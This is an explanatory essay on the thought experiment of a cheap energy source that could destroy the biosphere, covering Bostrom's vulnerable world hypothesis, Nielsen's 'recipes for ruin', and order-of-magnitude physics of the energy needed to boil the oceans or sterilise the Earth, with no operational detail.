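# A cheap energy source that could destroy the biosphere: the thought experiment, the physics and the problem of defense

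## The thought experiment and its best-known version

In this thought experiment, someone discovers an energy source so large, cheap and easy to use that a small group of people could destroy all life on Earth with it. Writers on catastrophic risk use this scenario and several similar ones to ask how much of humanity's safety comes from its laws and institutions, and how much from the fact that great destruction has so far been difficult and expensive.

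It helps to separate three claims about the source. The first is that it is possible, meaning that no law of nature forbids it. The second is that it is likely, which is a prediction about what research will eventually find. The third is that somebody already knows how to build it, but there is no evidence for this. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks), writes that nobody yet knows of any cheap and easy technology that could end humanity.

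### Five conditions

The danger depends on five conditions all being true. The source must be able to release enough energy to wreck the biosphere, meaning all life on Earth and the air, water and soil that sustain it. People must be able to discover it. It must be cheap. A small group must be able to use it without an army or an industry behind them. And it must be hard to defend against. If any one of these conditions fails, a different problem remains, usually one that societies already live with.

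An energy source that is cheap and easy to use but doesn't supply a vast amount of energy lets each user do local damage, as petrol and explosives already do. That damage can add up if enough people do it, as happens in the best-known version of the scenario, but life on Earth would go on.

The source could be physically possible and still never be found, in which case it would do no harm. Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that the space of possible designs is so large that most of the technologies nature allows will never be invented, however long people search. This offers only limited reassurance, because people do not search at random. Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that dangerous new weapons seldom turn up by chance. They come from better understanding, which helps people know where to look.

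If an energy source is vast but expensive, the danger comes from states. Nuclear arsenals come close to this case. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Nielsen judges that by 1960 the great powers could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's total resources. Governments that can afford such weapons have cities and citizens to lose, so rivals can deter them, and they are few enough to negotiate treaties. Nuclear war remains possible, but the risk depends on the incentives of a few governments rather than on the state of mind of any one person among billions.

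Cost and manpower usually rise together, but a cheap energy source could still need many people. Suppose anyone could afford the materials, but operating the source took ten thousand trained people several years. The organisers would have to find ten thousand people willing to end the world, or deceive most of them about the purpose, and a single informer could stop the work.

Fire shows how far good defence can tame a technology that is dangerous and easy to use. Anyone with a match can start a fire, and it can then sustain itself. Societies have managed the danger by changing the surroundings in which matches burn rather than by making matches safe. Nielsen puts American spending on fire safety at more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, which went on better materials, building codes, detection and response.

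The energy-source version of the thought experiment has no canonical text. It appears in fragments, some of them older than nuclear physics. Today in Science History reprints a remark from the years after the discovery of radioactivity that whoever learned to control the energy inside heavy atoms would hold "a weapon by which he could destroy the Earth if he chose". H. G. Wells put an atomic bomb into his novel *The World Set Free*, and Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) traced the idea to the chemist Frederick Soddy's book on radium. The economist Tyler Cowen came nearest to the modern form in August 2008, in Marginal Revolution's *Will’s theorem*. He answered an argument that energy is not scarce by saying that one could equally write "destructive energy is not scarce", and he asked how long a world would last if determined individuals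 could blow it up.

Nielsen (2023) gives a sharper formulation in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager, with $10,000 and a month's work, build a world-destroying device without arousing any security concerns. The question includes nearly all of the five conditions, two of them with numbers. Nielsen insists that it is a question about physics and present human capabilities, so it has an answer whether or not anybody knows it. He reports that the people he has asked expect widely different answers.

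### Easy nukes

The version people usually discuss replaces the unnamed energy source with nuclear explosives. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it "easy nukes" and creates it by changing a single fact in the history of physics.

On the morning of 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, who had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed Szilard so much that he went out for a walk, and during the walk he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off further ones. Reactors and bombs both depend on it. Later research showed that a bomb also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that both are very hard and expensive to produce. Szilard could not have known that in 1933. Bostrom supposes that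 the research had come out the other way, and that some metal, some glass and a battery had been enough. (They are not. The arrangement is a fiction, and Bostrom says so.)

In this altered history, Szilard's first thought is to keep his discovery secret. Few physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, but telling them would spread the knowledge he wants to contain. Meanwhile physics advances, and some years later any inventive science student could reach the insight that took a genius in 1933.

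So Szilard turns to Albert Einstein, as he did in real life, and they write to President Roosevelt. In reality, the American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could. The Soviet Union tested its own four years after the war, and at their peak the superpowers' arsenals held some 70,000 warheads. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. Bostrom partly credits treaties and efforts against proliferation. Those efforts could focus on controlling a rare material that any bomb maker needs. In the altered history, a bomb requires no rare material, and the government has two options.

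The government could ban research in nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The ban would meet enormous legal and political resistance, especially because the government could not explain its reasons without revealing the secret. Suppose that Roosevelt pushes it through anyway. Universities close their physics departments. The displaced students and professors wonder what the danger could be, and some of them work it out. A few tell colleagues to impress them, and someone who opposes the ban publishes the secret as a matter of principle. Something similar happened in the late 1970s, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's author defended this as a blow against government secrecy.

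A leak becomes nearly certain as more people learn the secret. If each of *n* people who know it has an independent probability *p* of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 insiders and a one per cent chance for each, that is about 95 per cent. Even if nobody in the United States talks, scientists abroad will make the discovery themselves. The historical record supports Bostrom well on this point, since by his account the Soviet programme would have succeeded within another year or two even without its spies.

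The other course is to take away the ingredients. No government would attempt this until a few cities had been destroyed, but after that the political will might exist. A state could not ban metal, because civilization depends on it. It could ban glassmaking and confiscate windowpanes, though shards would remain in the landscape for a long time. It could also seize batteries and magnets, though some people would have hidden theirs. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people with grievances and people who were merely curious would keep destroying cities. The survivors would leave the towns and live without electricity or glass. The authorities would execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials, pay informers handsomely and raid homes.

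Bostrom calls this the optimistic outcome. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, until society has declined so far that nobody can assemble a bomb from the scrap. But survivors would remember such a powerful idea, and the danger would return once their descendants relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

The story gives good reason to think that neither secrecy nor confiscation would hold for long if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, but it is not evidence that any technology of that kind exists. It also brings out that the real world has been protected by the difficulty of making bomb material, which nobody arranged. The energy itself was never the obstacle. Nielsen calculates that a one-kiloton explosion releases a little over four trillion joules, roughly what $50,000 buys in wholesale electricity.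 If there had been an easy way to concentrate and release that energy, the physicists of the 1930s would not have known until they discovered it.

Easy nukes also differs from the energy-source scenario in how many users a catastrophe requires. Each bomb ruins one city, so the catastrophe needs hundreds of users, though they need not plan together or know of one another. Bostrom describes a trade-off between ease and destructiveness. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort instead produced a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilization would last only a few years, because one successful group is enough. An energy source that could destroy the biosphere is at the destructive end of this trade-off, so it could be much harder to use than the glass-and-battery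 bomb and still be far more dangerous.

### The urn and the vulnerable world hypothesis

The story builds on Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray, including nuclear weapons. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. He adds that balls cannot be put back, because a society cannot un-invent a technology.

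The vulnerable world hypothesis is the conjecture that the urn holds at least one black ball. As Bostrom states it, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities with which "the devastation of civilization" becomes "extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom calls the way the world is organised now the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make an illegal act virtually impossible, even if more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited. States cannot reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives are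 diverse. Many people and governments pursue money, power, status and comfort, but a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

Scholars of international relations have long described the international system as anarchic because no government stands above the states. Bostrom's term also covers disorder within states. Some murders happen even in well-run countries that try hard to prevent them. A society can absorb that failure rate when a murderer kills one person or ten, but it could not if each murderer destroyed a city.

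Under the hypothesis, a world that adopted Bostrom's remedies of far stronger policing and global governance might survive a black ball. Bostrom treats whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, adding only that nobody could reasonably be confident, on present evidence, that it is false.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population of just over eight billion is more than 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The economic threshold is just as extreme. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom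 set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know when a catastrophe would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in how the world governs itself, and a billion deaths would be bad enough. He also mentions a stronger version, in which the default outcome is the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent ruin of its prospects.

Destroying the biosphere is a much stronger outcome than either. A disaster could kill just over 15 per cent of people and leave the oceans, forests and soil much as they were. Even human extinction would leave most other species in place. An energy source that met all five conditions would make Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis true, given that an apocalyptic residual exists. But the hypothesis could also be true without any danger to life as such, for example if a weapon let scattered individuals ruin a few hundred cities. Evidence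 for the hypothesis therefore falls well short of showing that anyone could sterilise the planet.

The hypothesis is also wider than the energy scenario because some of Bostrom's black balls involve no lone destroyers. He imagines weapons that give an advantage to whichever great power strikes first, and a version of global warming so severe that millions of ordinary, self-interested choices together cause disaster. A cheap source of overwhelming energy belongs to the class he names after easy nukes, in which destruction becomes too easy for individuals and small groups.

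### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen calls this narrower class recipes for ruin. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) gives the fullest definition of such a recipe, as a simple, inexpensive, easily followed procedure that does catastrophic damage to humanity and is open to "an individual or small group with a typical education and typical resources". The damage required varies between his essays. In 2023 it was the end of humanity or at least catastrophic, world-changing harm, and in 2025 it was the end of humanity or, say, the death of more than 90 per cent of people. Easy nukes might not qualify by the 2025 standard. Nielsen also equates the existence of such a recipe with the vulnerable world hypothesis. This is looser than Bostrom's own usage, because Bostrom's threshold for damage is far lower and his black balls include technologies that only great powers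 can use.

Whether a technology is a recipe for ruin depends on its surroundings and on what other technologies exist, as well as on the laws of physics. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune, and a missile is less of a threat if an effective shield already exists. Nielsen uses the term "dominant recipes for ruin" for those that are extremely hard to defend against regardless of such circumstances. His example is a cheap and easy way to create a large black hole on the surface of the Earth, which he considers logically possible but implausible and does not worry about. The energy source in the thought experiment would also be a dominant recipe, because the thought experiment assumes that defence is hard.

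One of Nielsen's illustrations comes closer to that source than easy nukes does. His 2023 notes describe a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface covered in magnesium sand, each grain with a thin inert coat. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to set the sand on fire. Magnesium burns so hot that it can break down the surrounding carbon dioxide and burn with the oxygen, and the fire spreads from grain to grain across the planet. Nielsen made only rough checks of the chemistry and did no detailed calculation. The example illustrates how a vulnerable world might look to its inhabitants, who would have every reason to think they were safe until shortly before the end, even though only their ignorance protected them.

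### Friendly worlds, and worlds in between

Many people instead assume, without ever stating it, that science and technology will go on producing problems of a manageable size. Nielsen says he believed this for most of his life, and he calls it the Friendly World Hypothesis. His definition is roughly that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists.

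Nielsen deliberately did not make this hypothesis the plain denial of Bostrom's. To deny that devastation will become extremely likely is a weak claim, compatible with a 50% chance of disaster. Nielsen preferred a position that somebody might hold, even though it left a middle ground between the two hypotheses. They could also both be true, because Bostrom writes of civilization being devastated and Nielsen of its being extinguished. This would happen if new weapons sooner or later killed a fifth of humanity but never came close to killing everyone else. Anyone who argues for a "friendly" world therefore needs to say which outcome they are ruling out.

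By February 2026 Nielsen had come to think that the true-or-false question was poorly put. In *Which Future?* he proposes asking instead how vulnerable the world is, on a scale where humanity's position shifts as its technologies and institutions change. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not have driven humanity to extinction, whereas by 1960 they plausibly could. He judges that, as of 2026, bioengineering has put world-changing destruction within plausible reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. The practical task, which he calls the vulnerable world problem, is to develop ideas and institutions that steer research and invention away from catastrophe on the scale of civilization.

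The proposal is useful because price, the number of people needed and the strength of defences all change by degrees, so a society can track them long before any black ball appears. But Nielsen offers no unit of vulnerability, and his three dates rest on judgement, which is contested for the last one. Thinking in degrees can also mislead when the harm is extreme. A society can learn from the first use of a weapon that ruins one or two cities, but not from the first use of an energy source that destroys the biosphere, however gradually its price fell.

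## How much energy it would take, and where that energy is stored

The energy that the source in the thought experiment would have to release depends on how much it has to destroy. The outcome could be the end of civilization, the death of every human being, the sterilisation of the planet's surface, or the death of all life, including the microbes that live kilometres down in the rock. The most demanding of these outcomes takes tens of billions of times as much energy as the least demanding.

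A joule is about the energy needed to lift an apple one metre. The amounts here are large enough to need scientific notation, in which 10²⁰ means a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In 2025 the world's total energy supply, counting every fuel and every power station, exceeded 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*.

### From ruined cities to a molten surface

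Ending civilization takes little energy. A thousand bombs of ten kilotonnes each could ruin several hundred cities, the kind of catastrophe Bostrom imagined in his "easy nukes" scenario. Together they would release about 4 × 10¹⁶ joules, which the world now uses in less than 40 minutes. Even if each of the roughly 70,000 warheads at the Cold War peak had been as powerful as the American B83, a bomb of up to 1.2 megatonnes, setting off all of them would have released only about as much energy as the world now uses in seven months. Most were smaller. Bombs do so much harm because they release their energy in an instant, in the places where people live.

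Nobody has established how much energy it would take to kill all of humanity. The nearest natural comparison is the impact of the asteroid or comet that struck Chicxulub in Mexico 66 million years ago and probably wiped out about three quarters of all species. Geologists who have mapped the crater put the impact's energy at about 10²³ joules. The figure is uncertain, and *Assessments of the energy, mass and size of the Chicxulub Impactor* (Durand-Manterola and Cordero-Tercero, 2014) gives a much higher range, from 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 5.8 × 10²⁵ joules.

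Each year, the Earth receives far more energy from sunlight than the lower of these estimates. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) put human energy production at roughly 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet. A year of sunlight is therefore about 6 × 10²⁴ joules, and sunlight delivers as much energy as a 10²³-joule impact about every six days.

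The impact killed mainly by throwing dust, soot and sulfur into the air, which blocked that sunlight and left the Earth dark and cold. How bad the winter was depended on the rock the asteroid hit as well as on the energy of the impact. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* (2025) estimates that the impact released 67 billion tonnes of sulfur, plus or minus 39 billion. That is about a fifth of what earlier models had suggested, so the winter may have been milder than researchers had thought.

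The effect of a similar impact on people is hard to predict. The only land animals heavier than 25 kilograms to survive Chicxulub were a few cold-blooded species, though about 90 per cent of bony fish species survived. Most people weigh more than 25 kilograms, but unlike the dinosaurs, they can store food and heat their shelters.

Those survival figures come from *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017), which considers a much more demanding outcome, killing the hardiest animals known. It takes these to be tardigrades, eight-legged creatures about half a millimetre long. Tardigrades can survive a few minutes at −272 °C or at 150 °C, and decades at −20 °C. They tolerate the vacuum of space, the pressure at the bottom of the deepest ocean trench and about a thousand times the radiation dose that would kill a person.

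The three physicists went through the ways in which a cosmic disaster might kill such animals everywhere. Darkness would not do it, because communities around volcanic vents on the sea floor do not depend on sunlight. Radiation strong enough to reach tardigrades through more than a few metres of water would boil the water above them first. Stripping away the atmosphere would take more energy than boiling the oceans, and the remaining seawater would then evaporate to form a new one. That left heat. The energy needed to warm the oceans is the mass of the water, multiplied by the energy that warms each kilogram by one degree, multiplied by the number of degrees:

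*E* = 1.35 × 10²¹ kg × 4,184 J per kg per °C × 100 °C ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁶ J

Sloan and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because in a real disaster most of the heat would collect near the sea surface and leave the depths cooler.

Turning the hot water into steam takes several times as much energy as heating it. *Risks for Life on Proxima b from Sterilizing Impacts* (2020) gives about 3 × 10²⁷ joules for evaporation, so heating and then evaporating the oceans would take roughly 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. Citron and Stewart (2022), in *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth*, use a somewhat higher figure of 5 × 10²⁷ joules. They also mention that boiling off only the top 200 metres, where there is enough light for photosynthesis, would ruin life in the sea. That would take about a twentieth of the energy needed for the whole ocean.

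Sloan and colleagues count all life as lost once the oceans boil, but Citron and Stewart note that organisms deep underground could survive. They argue that sterilisation would be certain only if the whole surface and the upper crust melted. They simulated collisions between the early Earth and bodies 1,500 to 3,400 kilometres across, and found that melting the entire surface takes a body between 2,000 and 2,700 kilometres wide. Some impacts at the lower end of that range left more than half of the surface solid. The masses and speeds in the simulations imply that melting the entire surface takes a few times 10³⁰ joules.

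This probably overstates the minimum, because an impact is an inefficient way to heat a planet's crust. Much of the energy in the simulations went deep into the Earth, and in glancing collisions most of it flew off into space with the debris. Even the most heat-tolerant microbes die well before rock melts. Citron and Stewart cite a limit of 80 to 110 °C for them, and mention that such microbes might live in the upper four kilometres of the crust. Warming that layer by 100 °C worldwide would take only about 6 × 10²⁶ joules, roughly the energy needed to bring the oceans to the boil. No known process could heat rock that evenly, so the energy needed in practice to kill everything lies between these two figures.

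The highest energy on the scale is the Earth's gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to blow the planet apart so that the pieces never fall back together. For a ball of uniform density, it equals three tenths of the planet's mass multiplied by the square of its escape velocity. The Earth's escape velocity is 11.2 kilometres per second, which gives about 2 × 10³² joules, at least 20 times the energy an impact would need to melt the surface.

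| Event | Energy in joules | Years of world energy use at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| World energy supply in 2025 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Chicxulub impact, common estimate | 10²³ | 170 |
| One year of sunlight reaching the Earth | 6 × 10²⁴ | 10,000 |
| Heating the oceans by 100 °C | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 900,000 |
| Heating and evaporating the oceans | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 6 million |
| Melting the whole surface with an impact | a few × 10³⁰ | several billion |
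| Blowing the Earth apart | 2 × 10³² | more than 300 billion |

### Why nobody could carry the energy in

Suppose that a small group wanted to evaporate the oceans and had to bring all the energy with them. The most compact supply that physics allows is the complete conversion of matter into energy. Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² gives the yield, where *m* is the mass converted and *c* is the speed of light:

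*m* = *E* / *c*² = 3.6 × 10²⁷ J ÷ (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰ kg

That is 40 million tonnes, or between six and seven times the weight of the Great Pyramid of Giza. Any other fuel would weigh far more. The group would need at least ten billion tonnes even of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that researchers hope to burn in fusion reactors. Moving such a load would take an industry, which the group in the thought experiment does not have.

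Smaller catastrophes would take much less matter. Completely converting about 1,100 tonnes to energy would match the common estimate for the Chicxulub impact, and a heavy freight train can pull several times that weight. Converting less than half a kilogram would release as much energy as the thousand bombs that ruin several hundred cities. Weight alone therefore rules out importing enough energy to boil the oceans, but it would not prevent someone from importing enough to destroy civilization, and it may not prevent them from importing enough to destroy humanity.

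The energy also has to arrive quickly. Sunlight brings the Earth enough energy to evaporate the oceans about every 600 years, yet they have stayed liquid for billions of years because the planet radiates that energy back into space. An Earth wrapped in steam would lose heat too, and Citron and Stewart cite a cooling rate of 150 watts per square metre. At that rate, the heat needed to evaporate the oceans would escape in roughly 1,500 years, so a source that released it over a much longer period would never fully evaporate them.

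### Energy that is already there

A small group could therefore boil the oceans only if the energy were already in place and they just had to release it. Dry wood is a metastable store, meaning matter that would release its energy if some barrier didn't prevent it. Wood can lie in a forest for years, surrounded by the oxygen it needs to burn, because it has to get hot before it catches fire. A match supplies that heat and is the trigger, the small input that starts a much larger release. On Nielsen's imaginary planet of magnesium sand, the store covers the whole surface and a spark is enough to trigger it.

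The Earth's largest accessible store of this kind may be the deuterium in seawater. About one hydrogen atom in every 7,000 is deuterium, whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. Each cubic metre of seawater contains about 34 grams of deuterium, according to course slides on Cococubed, an astrophysics teaching site. The oceans hold roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres of water, and therefore about 45 trillion tonnes of deuterium. Planet Forward's *Is There a Practical Form of Nuclear Fusion?* gives nearly the same total.

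Estimates of the energy per kilogram of deuterium vary more. The slides give about 100 trillion joules for deuterium-deuterium fusion, or 4.5 × 10³⁰ joules for all the oceans. College Physics Answers, a textbook-solutions site, uses 337 trillion joules per kilogram, which gives a total of 1.5 × 10³¹ joules. The higher yield is roughly what deuterium releases if the products of the first reactions also fuse with deuterium. Both sources are teaching materials rather than research papers, but the arithmetic is easy to check, and 10³¹ joules is a reasonable round number.

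The lower total is more than 1,000 times the energy needed to evaporate the oceans, and the higher one is about 4,000 times. Each litre of seawater contains at least three billion joules of fusion energy, while heating and evaporating it takes less than three million. A fusion reaction started in seawater would die out because heat would escape faster than the reaction produced it.

Stores of energy large enough to destroy the biosphere therefore certainly exist. Their existence does not imply that anything could trigger them, and nobody knows of a way to trigger the deuterium. The deuterium shows that a planet can look calm while holding thousands of times the energy needed to sterilise its surface.

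### Gain, and the price of a kilotonne

The useful measure for a trigger is its gain, the energy released divided by the energy supplied. A match gives off about 1,000 joules. If it starts a fire that consumes 10,000 tonnes of dry wood, the fire releases nearly 2 × 10¹⁴ joules, so the gain is nearly 200 billion. Such a large gain is ordinary, because once a fire can sustain itself, its gain depends on how much fuel it can reach.

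Nielsen asks about a bright teenager with $10,000. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the wholesale price Nielsen uses, that would buy about 7 × 10¹¹ joules of electricity. To evaporate the oceans with it, the device would need a gain of about 5 × 10¹⁵, some 25,000 times that of the match in the forest. Without any gain, the electricity would cost about $50 quintillion, more than 400,000 years of the world's present economic output.

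The price of energy matters little when the energy is already stored, as nuclear weapons show. Some cost less per kilotonne of yield than the same amount of energy would cost as electricity, which Nielsen puts at about $50,000. A Brookings study that he cites put the cost of a B83 bomb at $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including research, development and testing but not keeping it in service. Nielsen converts this to about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. A bomb can cost less than the equivalent electricity because its energy was already in the atomic nuclei, so its makers do not have to supply it. They pay for rare material and the means of releasing its energy.

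A trigger can also act on a flow of energy instead of a store. In a runaway greenhouse, heat evaporates part of the ocean, and the extra water vapour traps more heat, which evaporates more water. The initial disaster only has to start the process because sunlight supplies the rest of the energy. Sloan and colleagues suggest that this could lower the energy needed to sterilise a planet about a hundredfold, though they say the precise details are unknown. The threshold would then be close to 6 × 10²⁴ joules, or about one year of the sunlight reaching Earth. Releasing that much energy would still mean converting some 60,000 tonnes of matter entirely into energy, so a small group would need a second trigger to set off the first.

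### Agents that make more of themselves

Living things also draw on a flow of energy, which they can spread through a growing population. Photosynthetic microbes get their energy from sunlight and other microbes get theirs from living or dead matter, so a person who releases one supplies almost no energy.

Such growth can be very fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week and that floating plants of the duckweed family can do so in less than 48 hours. One species of bacterium reportedly doubles in under ten minutes. A hundred doublings multiply a population by about 10³⁰, roughly the ratio between the mass of all life on Earth and the mass of a single bacterium. At ten minutes each, they would take less than 17 hours. No organism comes close to sustaining this growth in nature, because food runs out or competitors, predators and viruses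 hold it back. Whether a self-replicating agent threatens the biosphere therefore depends far more on what it can eat and what can stop it than on the energy needed to start it.

Microbes have transformed the planet in this way at least once. The air contained almost no free oxygen until about 2.4 billion years ago, when oxygen began to build up as waste from microbes that used sunlight to split water. Geologists call this the Great Oxidation. Oxygen is poisonous to many organisms that evolved without it, and its rise drove them out of much of the surface environment. It may also have helped cause a severe ice age. Nobody knows how much life died, because microbes leave few fossils.

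The Great Oxidation is good evidence that self-replicating organisms can remake a planet's chemistry using only sunlight for energy. It is much weaker evidence that they could cause a sudden catastrophe, because the change took many millions of years, which gave life time to adapt. Organisms that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in the guts of animals, and other organisms evolved to breathe it.

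Biologists now worry about an artificial organism that could act much faster. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed versions, like gloves, and life on Earth consistently uses one version of each. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite versions. Nielsen reports that some scientists expect ordinary immune defences to fail to recognise them, which would let them spread unchecked and cause a mass extinction. Researchers had been pursuing some of the basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity, but in late 2024 many of them joined in a warning in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse included mirror bacteria among the destructive technologies that faster scientific progress might bring within reach, arguing that the human immune system has little defence against them.

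The warning is more credible because some of the people who gave it had wanted to do the research. But it is still a prediction about organisms that nobody has observed. The danger depends partly on how well mirror bacteria could feed in a world made mostly of molecules with the opposite handedness. If the prediction is right, they could kill people, animals and crops on a scale that would end civilization, and perhaps humanity. Even then, the Earth would still have life for as long as the mirror bacteria survived.

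## Why no known physical law forbids it

No known physical law rules out a cheap way to set off a store of energy large enough to sterilise the Earth's surface, though nobody knows how to do this with the deuterium in seawater or any other such store. Physics does rule out some energy sources. For example, the second law of thermodynamics forbids an engine that runs on the ocean's heat alone, which would have been a vast and free source of energy.

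### Conservation and entropy

Conservation of energy limits how much a source can release, because energy can move or change form but the total never changes. A kilogram of matter can give up at most *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. This limit does not depend on the skill, wealth or number of the people who start the release, so it is the same for a teenager as for a government. A dry forest, for example, gives off the same heat whether lightning or a child with a match sets it alight.

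The second law of thermodynamics concerns entropy, which is roughly a measure of how widely energy has spread out. The total entropy of an isolated system never falls. Heat flowing into an object raises its entropy by the amount of heat divided by the absolute temperature, which is 373 kelvin for boiling water. The heat needed to evaporate the oceans would therefore raise their entropy by about

3.6 × 10²⁷ J ÷ 373 K ≈ 10²⁵ J/K

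The fuel might lose some entropy as it reacted, but far less than the released heat would add to the surroundings. The second law permits the release because total entropy would rise. If anything, the law makes destruction easier than construction, because living things need a constant supply of energy to keep their entropy low, while heat alone is enough to kill them.

### What the laws do exclude

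The law of conservation of energy excludes a machine that puts out more energy than it takes in without drawing on a store. The second law of thermodynamics excludes a less obvious perpetual-motion machine, one that takes heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turns all of it into work. Cooling the oceans by 1 °C would release 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules, more than 9,000 years of world energy use at the 2025 rate. Any ship could collect some of that heat, but an engine also needs a colder place to discharge heat into. Engineers can use the temperature difference between warm surface water and cold deep water, though even a perfect engine would turn only about 7 per cent of the heat into work. In *Available Energy*, the American physicist Robert Millikan (1928) suggested that the second law had perhaps been more useful for preventing wasted effort than for improving engines.

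The laws also rule out drawing net energy from a system in its lowest energy state. Sand does not burn because its silicon has already combined with oxygen. Iron nuclei have nearly the lowest energy per particle of any nuclei, so neither splitting nor fusing them yields energy. But whether a state is the lowest depends on which changes are possible. Iron would release nearly all its mass as energy if its protons and neutrons could themselves decay.

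Even empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. The forum essay *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that it is only metastable, and so could decay to a lower state, at 70 per cent. It also concludes that the present state will probably last far longer than the universe's current age, and that nobody could deliberately trigger the decay. These conclusions depend on measured particle masses, because no general principle guarantees that the vacuum is stable.

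### Barriers and chain reactions

A metastable store keeps its energy because its particles have to cross an energy barrier before they can release it. At ordinary temperatures, a few particles have enough energy to cross by chance. The fraction is roughly e^(−*B*), where *B* is the height of the barrier divided by the typical thermal energy of a particle. If *B* is 40, the fraction is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Doubling the absolute temperature halves *B* to 20 and raises the fraction about 500 million times. Heating can therefore turn a reaction that was too slow to notice into a fire.

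A fire is a chain reaction too, because burning wood heats the wood next to it. If each event in a chain reaction causes *k* more events on average, a single event leads to an average of *k*ⁿ events in the *n*th round after it. With *k* = 2, the tenth round has 1,024 events and the eightieth has more than 10²⁴, about the number of molecules in two tablespoons of water.

With *k* = 0.9, by contrast, the reaction dies out. A thousand starting events lead to only about 10,000 in total, including the first thousand. With *k* = 1.1, growth is slower than doubling, but a single event still leads to 10²⁴ events per round after about 580 rounds. Below the threshold of *k* = 1, the energy released depends on how much the user puts in, while above it the reaction grows until fuel runs short or conditions change.

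*k* is the number of possible triggers each event produces, multiplied by the chance that each one sets off another event before it is lost. In a fire, the losses include heat that escapes into the air or dries damp wood. In a reactor, they include neutrons that escape or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. Physicists have to measure or calculate these quantities for each material and arrangement, as the Manhattan Project's scientists did when they asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. No general principle keeps *k* below 1 for the energy stores that would be dangerous.

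### The argument over atomic energy

Scientists argued for almost forty years about whether anyone could release the energy in atoms. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) follows the argument from the discovery of radioactivity to 1939. Frederick Soddy, then working with Rutherford in Montreal, was the first to warn the public of the danger. In 1903 he called the Earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", which might need only a suitable detonator. In 1904 he said that anyone who took hold of the "lever by which a parsimonious nature regulates so jealously the output" of atomic energy would have a weapon that could destroy the Earth (Today in Science History).

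Soddy also noticed that when one radioactive atom broke up, it did not cause another to do so, whereas in a chemical explosive the breakdown of some molecules sets off others. For radioactive decay, *k* was therefore zero. Rutherford joked in 1903 that a proper detonator might send a wave of disintegration through all matter and turn the globe into helium. By 1914 he was discouraging such talk, because every attempt to change the rate of radioactive decay had failed.

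In Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, published in 1914, a scientist learns in 1933 to induce radioactivity in heavy elements, and about twenty years later countries drop bombs that keep exploding for weeks. Wells had the physics wrong, but he foresaw the political problem. Destruction in the novel becomes so easy that "any little body of malcontents could use it". Rutherford thought human control of radioactive decay did not look at all promising.

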